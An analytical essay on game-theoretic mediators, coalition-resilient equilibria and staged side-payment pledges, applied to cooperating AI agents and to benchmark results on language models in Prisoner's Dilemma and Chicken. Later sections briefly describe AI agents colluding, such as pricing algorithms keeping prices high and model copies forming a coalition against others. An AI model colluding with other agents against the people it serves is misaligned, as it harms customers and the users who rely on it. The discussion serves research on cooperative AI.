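If the receiver has only two actions, the mediator can't improve either player's best payoff. For example, the receiver may be a judge who must either convict or acquit. A prosecutor who wants a conviction will report whatever makes a conviction most likely, so her reports can reveal only which verdict she wants. If the judge does better by following her wishes than by ignoring them, the prosecutor can state them directly. Otherwise the judge gets no useful advice, with or without a mediator.

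An outsider can still benefit. For example, suppose states 0 and 1 are equally likely. The receiver's payoff is 1 if the action matches the state, 1/2 for action 0 in state 1, and 0 for action 1 in state 0. The sender also prefers action 0 in state 0. The outsider's payoff is 1 if the receiver chooses action 1 in state 0, and 0 otherwise.

The mediator always recommends 1 in state 1, and tosses a coin to decide between recommending 0 and 1 in state 0. When the receiver hears "1", the state is 1 with probability 2/3. She expects 2/3 from obeying and 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 from choosing 0, so she has no reason to disobey. The outsider gets 1/4 on average.

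With direct talk, the outsider gets 0. The receiver initially gives state 1 a probability of 1/2, and will choose action 1 only if this rises to at least 2/3. In state 0, the sender can always avoid messages that would raise it, but she can't control the mediator's coin in the same way.

#### A game in which both players gain

With three actions, a mediator can help both players. In an example by Arieli and colleagues, there are three equally likely states and three actions, both numbered 0, 1 and 2. The sender gets 1 if the action equals the state. The receiver gets 1 if the action is one higher than the state, counting 0 as one higher than 2. Each gets 0 otherwise.

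The sender reports the state to the mediator, who tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend the sender's preferred action or the receiver's. Each player gets 1/2 on average. The sender can't do better by lying. If the state is 0 and she reports 2, the mediator recommends 2 or 0, which still gives her 1/2 on average. If she reports 1, he recommends 1 or 2, and she gets nothing. A receiver who is told to choose 1 knows that the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Choosing 1 or 2 gives her 1/2 on average and choosing 0 gives her nothing, so she can't gain by ignoring the recommendation.

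With direct talk, both players always get less than 1/2. Tossing a coin together, as the drivers in Chicken did, doesn't help, because the receiver must learn the recommendation without learning the state. The proof first shows that both players must get the same payoff in any equilibrium. Otherwise, the player with the lower payoff could get the other's payoff instead. The sender could do this by talking as if the state were one lower, and the receiver by always choosing one action higher.

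For both to get 1/2, the receiver must never choose the action that gives neither of them a payoff. By the end of the conversation, she must therefore always be able to rule out one state and consider the other two equally likely. If she rules out state 2, for example, she chooses action 1, which benefits her in state 0 and the sender in state 1.

But the sender can exploit such a conversation. She picks a state at random and talks as if it were the true one, until she is about to rule out a state, say state 2. If the true state is 1, which has a probability of 1/3, she rules out state 2 and gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise, she doesn't rule it out, and the receiver chooses 2 or 0. The true state is equally likely to be 2 or 0, so she gets a payoff of 1 half the time. Her average payoff is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which is more than 1/2, so the conversation was not an equilibrium.

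A mediator becomes less useful when there are more senders. With three senders and a receiver, four players in all, direct talk can replace any mediator in a synchronous system. With two senders, a mediator can't make all three players better off than they are in every equilibrium of direct talk. If it could, the players could use one of those worse equilibria as a punishment, and three players with a punishment strategy can replace a mediator with direct talk. Arieli and colleagues leave open which two-player games benefit from a mediator.

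### Giving colluders a reason to betray each other

The thresholds for replacing a mediator rise with the size of the coalition. In *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions*, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024) avoid this by giving the designer more power and accepting a weaker guarantee. The designer can add actions to a game and choose their payoffs, but can't change the payoffs of existing actions.

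The guarantee is a *semi-strong* Nash equilibrium. A coalition's plan counts as a threat only if every member of the coalition gains from it and none could gain more by abandoning it alone. The preprint *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) gives the example of three pirates sharing 300 coins, each of whom can cooperate or defect. If exactly two defect, they get 150 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise all three get 100. Universal cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, but two pirates can gain by defecting together.

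The designer now adds the action "betray", which matters only if exactly two pirates don't cooperate. If one of them defects and the other betrays, the betrayer kills the defector and takes all 300 coins. If both betray, they kill each other and the third pirate gets the coins. Two pirates who agree to defect would get 150 coins each, but either could get 300 by betraying the other, so cooperation is semi-strong.

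The main theorem is that a designer can do this for any Nash equilibrium in any game with bounded payoffs. If the players' types are independent, the intended equilibrium also gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium of the new game. For correlated types, Geffner and Tennenholtz prove only that it gives every group of two or more players at least as much in total.

Equilibria in which players randomize are harder to protect, because any action might be legitimate. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1 and gets 1 if at least half the players choose the same number as they do, and 0 otherwise. Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium, but players who agree on a number can do better. The designer lets players bet on each other's choices. A player gains 1/2 for a correct bet and loses 1/2 for a wrong one, and the target of a correct bet loses a large amount, say 3.

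Betting on someone who chooses at random gains nothing on average. But if two players agree to choose 0, each can gain 1/2 by betting that the other will do so. The target of such a bet would prefer to switch to 1, because the fine of 3 is more than the game can pay her, so the agreement does not hold. In general, a correct bet on an action with equilibrium probability p pays 1 − p, and a wrong one loses p.

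Nobody bets in the intended equilibrium, so the designer doesn't have to pay anyone. How large the promised payoffs must be is still an open question. But the new game can have other equilibria. With three players choosing at random, player 1 can bet that player 3 will choose 0 while player 2 bets that he will choose 1. Player 3 then pays the fine whatever he does, and the other two get the same as they would have without betting. Geffner and Tennenholtz cite experiments in which people tend to settle on the equilibrium that is best for the group, but here players 1 and 2 have no personal reason to prefer that equilibrium.

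Combined with the protocols for k = 1, the method lets four players replace a mediator in a synchronous system, or five in an asynchronous one, with semi-strong protection against coalitions of any size. (The preprint's numbers were three and four.) But this protection depends on colluders being willing to betray each other. If one person controls two of the pirates, he can collect all 300 coins by having both defect, and he gains nothing by having one betray the other. A designer still needs k-resilience against someone who has several identities on a network.

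## Binding side payments and their use among AI agents

Talk doesn't change a game's payoffs, so it can't help two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but side payments can. A *side payment* is a binding promise to transfer payoff to another player if a named outcome occurs. In the version of the game described earlier, defecting always gives a player 1 more than cooperating. Suppose each player promises to transfer 1 to the other if the other cooperates. A player who defects against a cooperator now gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because promises of 1 leave both players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If they each promise 1.5 instead, cooperating is strictly better whatever the other player does.

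### Promises that backfire

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed that players with full information and no bargaining costs can fail to reach an efficient outcome when they all promise side payments at once and without limit. Each player uses promises to steer the others to her own advantage, which can destroy even an efficient equilibrium that the game already had. Many economists, following Ronald Coase, had believed that such players would always agree on contracts that lead to an efficient outcome.

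Geffner and colleagues illustrate the objection in their side payments paper with an asymmetric game of Chicken. The highest total payoff, 3, comes from driver 1 swerving while driver 2 goes straight, which gives them 1 and 2 respectively. But driver 1 can promise driver 2 a payment of 20 if exactly that happens. Swerving while driver 2 goes straight would then leave driver 1 with −19, which is worse than the −10 she gets in a crash. She will therefore go straight whatever driver 2 does, so driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 gets 2 instead of 1, driver 2 gets 0 instead of 2, and nobody pays the 20. If both drivers made such promises at the same time, going straight would be best for each of them and they would crash.

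Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, side payments don't always secure cooperation. In a game from Jackson and Wilkie, two players can each contribute to a public good. Both get 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promised to pay the other 2 for contributing, mutual contribution would be an equilibrium. But player 1 can instead promise to pay 1.1 if player 2 contributes alone and 3 if both contribute. Player 2 will then contribute regardless of what player 1 does, and player 1 has a reason not to contribute, since she would have to pay 3 if she did. She gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 instead of 2.

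Jackson and Wilkie expected institutions to emerge in such cases, including restrictions on the contracts that players may write. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, timing also matters, because two players who take turns making offers can sustain more efficient outcomes of a certain type than two who make them simultaneously.

### Pledging in small steps

One remedy would be to let any player cancel all the promises before the game starts. Geffner and colleagues show that this works, but consider it unrealistic because it lets players void each other's binding contracts. They propose a staged protocol instead:

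1. Each player makes pledges for any outcomes she likes. Her pledges for any one outcome can't exceed a fixed cap, δ, in each round. She can pledge to pay other players or to "burn" payoff, which means giving it up without anyone receiving it.
2. The players see all the pledges, which change the payoffs of the game.
3. Everyone votes on whether to continue. If all agree, they return to step 1.
4. If anyone disagrees, they play the game with the payoffs as they now stand.

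For example, suppose two players each choose A or B. Both get 0 if both choose A, and −2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. Player 2 prefers A whatever player 1 does, so (A, A) is the only equilibrium, although (B, B) has the highest total payoff. In a single round of promises, player 1 would offer player 2 no more than the 1 needed to make (B, B) an equilibrium. Player 2 would then get −2, which is worse than the 0 they would get without promises.

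Under the staged protocol with a cap of 1, player 1 pledges 1 to player 2 on (B, B) in each of six rounds, which changes the payoffs there from (10, −3) to (4, 3). Player 1 then votes to stop, and both choose B. (One sentence of the paper gives player 1's final payoff as 1, but the table and the arithmetic give 4.) If either player deviates, they end the pledging and both choose A.

This threat works because of the cap. A player who unilaterally leaves (A, A) loses 2, and a deviator can change each payoff by at most 1 before the other player stops the pledging. So (A, A) remains an equilibrium, and a deviator ends up with at most 0. The plan is a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, meaning it is an equilibrium from every point onwards, including after a deviation.

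### What the theorems require

The main result, Theorem 2, starts from a *non-degenerate* Nash equilibrium σ of any finite game. Let w be the highest total payoff in the game, and let x₁, …, xₙ be any division of w that gives each player i strictly more than σ does:

x₁ + … + xₙ = w and x_i > u_i(σ).

Then for some cap δ, the staged protocol has an equilibrium with exactly these payoffs. In Chicken, the equilibrium in which both drivers randomize gives them 2/13 and 0, so they can reach 1.5 each, compared with only 1.5 and 1 under the mediator's coin.

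Under Theorem 3, players who can only burn payoff can reach any outcome of the original game that gives everyone strictly more than σ, without changing that outcome's payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player pledges in small steps to burn 1 if she defects while the other cooperates. Both then cooperate, so neither burns anything. Burning can't help in the game with A and B, because no outcome is better than (A, A) for both players.

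An equilibrium is non-degenerate if every action a player doesn't use is strictly worse for her than those she does use, and if the equations that determine the players' probabilities have a Jacobian matrix (the table of their rates of change) with a nonzero determinant. Small changes in payoffs then move the equilibrium only slightly, so the threat of returning to it remains after each round. Most equilibria meet both conditions, but (A, A) in the following game doesn't.

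| Payoffs to players 1 and 2 | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 5 and 5 | 0 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 5 and 0 | 9 and 2 | 7 and 1 |
| Player 1 chooses C | 0 and 0 | 1 and 7 | 6 and 6 |

The players would like to move from (A, A) to (C, C), which has the highest total payoff, 12. But if player 2 chooses A, player 1 gets 5 from either A or B. Player 1 can break the tie by pledging to burn a tiny amount of her payoff in (A, A), which makes B her best action whatever player 2 does. She then stops the pledging, player 2's best reply is B, and they get 9 and 2. She prefers this to any division of 12 that gives both players more than 5, since that would leave her with less than 7. Player 2 could try to restore the tie by pledging to pay player 1 in (A, A), but player 1 can prevent this from working by also pledging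 a tiny amount to player 2 in (A, B). Because she only needs to pledge tiny amounts, no cap on pledges is small enough to stop her.

Theorem 3 as printed omits the word "non-degenerate", but its proof assumes the condition. This game shows that the theorem needs it, because burning alone gets player 1 a payoff of 9 instead of the 6 she would get in (C, C). If (A, A) gave each player 5.5 instead, the method would work with any cap below 0.25.

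The hardest case in the proof is an equilibrium that uses every action, because any pledge then affects the payoffs that sustain it. Geffner and colleagues construct a continuous path of games from the original to one in which the target outcome is an equilibrium. The old equilibrium remains an equilibrium in every game along the path, and the players follow the path in small steps.

The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to nUA/δ, where n is the number of players, U the largest payoff and A the largest number of actions available to any player. In the game with A and B, a cap of 0.1 would mean 60 rounds instead of six. Geffner and colleagues give no explicit value for δ, though they note that one could be derived from the proof and would usually be far smaller than necessary. A designer therefore can't yet use the theorem to tell how long the pledging will take.

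### Would players reach these equilibria?

Even when an equilibrium exists, players may not play it. They may not discover such an intricate plan, may disagree about how to divide the gains, or may settle on a new, inefficient equilibrium that the pledging has created. Geffner and colleagues reply that they spell out the plan, that players can fix a default division such as an equal split, and that bad equilibria can't be far from the original ones because any player can stop after the first round. They also cite evidence that people tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their interests align, but they don't claim this guarantees success.

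The point about stopping early is a good answer to Jackson and Wilkie, whose players can lose heavily in a single round. The default division is less convincing because it depends on which equilibrium the players start from. In Chicken, an equal split of the gains gives the drivers 2.5 and 0.5 if they start from the equilibrium in which driver 2 swerves, but about 1.58 and 1.42 if they start from the one in which both randomize, so they would have to agree on the starting point first. For AI agents, a designer could settle this by writing the default into the software.

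The threat may also not be credible. Suppose player 1 in the game with A and B stops after four pledges, when (B, B) gives the players 6 and 1. Under the plan, both players should then choose A and get 0. But (B, B) is now also an equilibrium, and both players prefer it. If player 1 expects player 2 to choose B anyway, she will stop early and get 6 instead of 4.

### The case for AI safety

Geffner does not appear to have argued publicly that his work serves AI safety. In the side payments paper, AI comes up only in the name of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). In their paper on lower bounds, Geffner and Halpern acknowledge grants from the US National Science Foundation, the US Army and Open Philanthropy, a funder whose causes include AI safety. They don't state the purpose of the Open Philanthropy grant.

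Geffner's co-authors Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) argue in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that a group of AI agents can do great harm even if each agent's goals are almost the same as ours. Conitzer, who directs FOCAL, also describes its work as relevant to AI existential safety in a Future of Life Institute profile, *Prof Vincent Conitzer*.

In their example, two agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower choice determines the service's quality, which is all people care about. Each agent's payoff is the lower number plus any bonus. The agent that chose the lower quality gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other has a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus an arbitrarily small part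 of what is at stake without changing this result.

Geffner's staged protocol could solve this problem, although neither paper makes the connection. Each agent would pledge to burn 1 if it chose 6 while the other chose 7. Dropping to 6 would then give an agent 9, no more than staying at 7, and no other quality would give it more than 9. If either agent broke the plan, both would go back to quality 0, where each gets 2.

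But welfare in the theorems includes only the players' own payoffs. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that people sometimes don't want AI agents to cooperate, for example when pricing algorithms could collude against customers. Binding pledges could help those algorithms keep prices high.

### Traffic with several AI planners

Geffner's work comes closest to AI systems in the traffic paper, where companies direct autonomous cars along a fast road and a slow one. A stable plan exists if more than 3/4 of the cars take the fast road when the companies compete for a single day. Under this plan, the companies split their traffic evenly between the roads until someone sends too many cars down the fast one. They then route selfishly for a fixed number of days before returning to the even split. No company has to hurt itself to punish the others, because selfish routing is its best response on those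 days.

With four equal companies, even the fast road takes 0.8 on punishment days, compared with an average of 0.75 under the even split, so each punishment day adds at least 0.05 to a car's travel time. Cheating saves at most 0.5, so eleven punishment days are enough to outweigh it, and the plan uses twelve. With two companies, the fast road takes only 2/3 on punishment days, so a car that always used it would do better during the punishment than under the even split.

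A stable plan always exists if every company controls less than a quarter of the cars, but none exists if one company controls more than half. Geffner and colleagues prove this only for the two-road network and conjecture that other networks have similar thresholds. The plan also assumes that cars and companies care enough about future days.

### How language models play these games

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in 1,535 high-stakes stories built on simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In one story, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each model played both sides. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 percent of all cases and in 47 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, while Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated in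 2 percent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

The benchmark is evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't test Geffner's protocols. Cobben and colleagues tried side payments, contracts and a mediator with six of the models, but only by describing the arrangement in the prompt. The mediator helped most, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, models that learned that the other driver would swerve often went straight, and crashes rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and to 26 percent with messages.

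### Which assumptions AI agents meet

The staged protocol requires all players to know each other's payoffs, and Geffner and colleagues leave games with private information as an open problem. A language model's payoffs are hard to determine. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the stories for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the share of best outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and gave only the payoffs, the models defected on each other in about 91 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. If the wording of a game changes an agent's choices this much, the other players can't safely infer its payoffs from the game's description.

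The protocols that replace a mediator depend less on payoffs and more on communication. Geffner and Halpern assume that every pair of players has a private channel, that every message eventually arrives, and that the recipient knows who sent it. Ordinary encryption can provide much of this between agents that belong to different companies. But a developer who records all the messages among its own agents, perhaps to monitor them for safety, can reconstruct every secret they share. The agents' users must then trust the developer much as they would have trusted a mediator.

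Pledges need someone or something to enforce them. Jackson and Wilkie assume that a court can observe what the players do. AI agents could use smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically, but the payments can depend only on things the program can measure. In the service example, the agents would need a reliable measure of each other's quality.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, most of whom worked for blockchain organizations, describe further weaknesses in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023). Whoever sets the order of transactions can see other people's commitments first and insert a profitable one of their own. This would undermine a protocol in which players commit simultaneously. Most systems at the time also penalized broken commitments instead of preventing them, which fails when the gain from cheating exceeds the penalty.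 Sun and colleagues cite a case in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a $20 million loss.

The most doubtful assumption is the limit on how many players collude. The side payments theorems cover only one deviator at a time, and the mediator theorems allow a fixed number. But many agents may be copies of one model. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that a copy may cooperate with the others because it expects them to choose as it does. This could help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it could also turn the copies into a coalition against everyone else. An attacker who can subvert one copy may be able to subvert the rest.

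Copies of a model don't always cooperate. The models in GT-HarmBench often defected when playing against themselves, although the stories presented the other player as a rival, not a copy. But a designer who can't rule out collusion has to count all the copies as one coalition. If six of 20 agents run the same model, the exact guarantee for asynchronous systems would require more than 24 agents. In the traffic example, if two of the four equal companies used copies of one planner that pursued their joint interest, they would count as a single company with half the cars. F would then fall to exactly 3/4, and no stable plan would exist, according to Geffner and colleagues' analysis of that borderline case.
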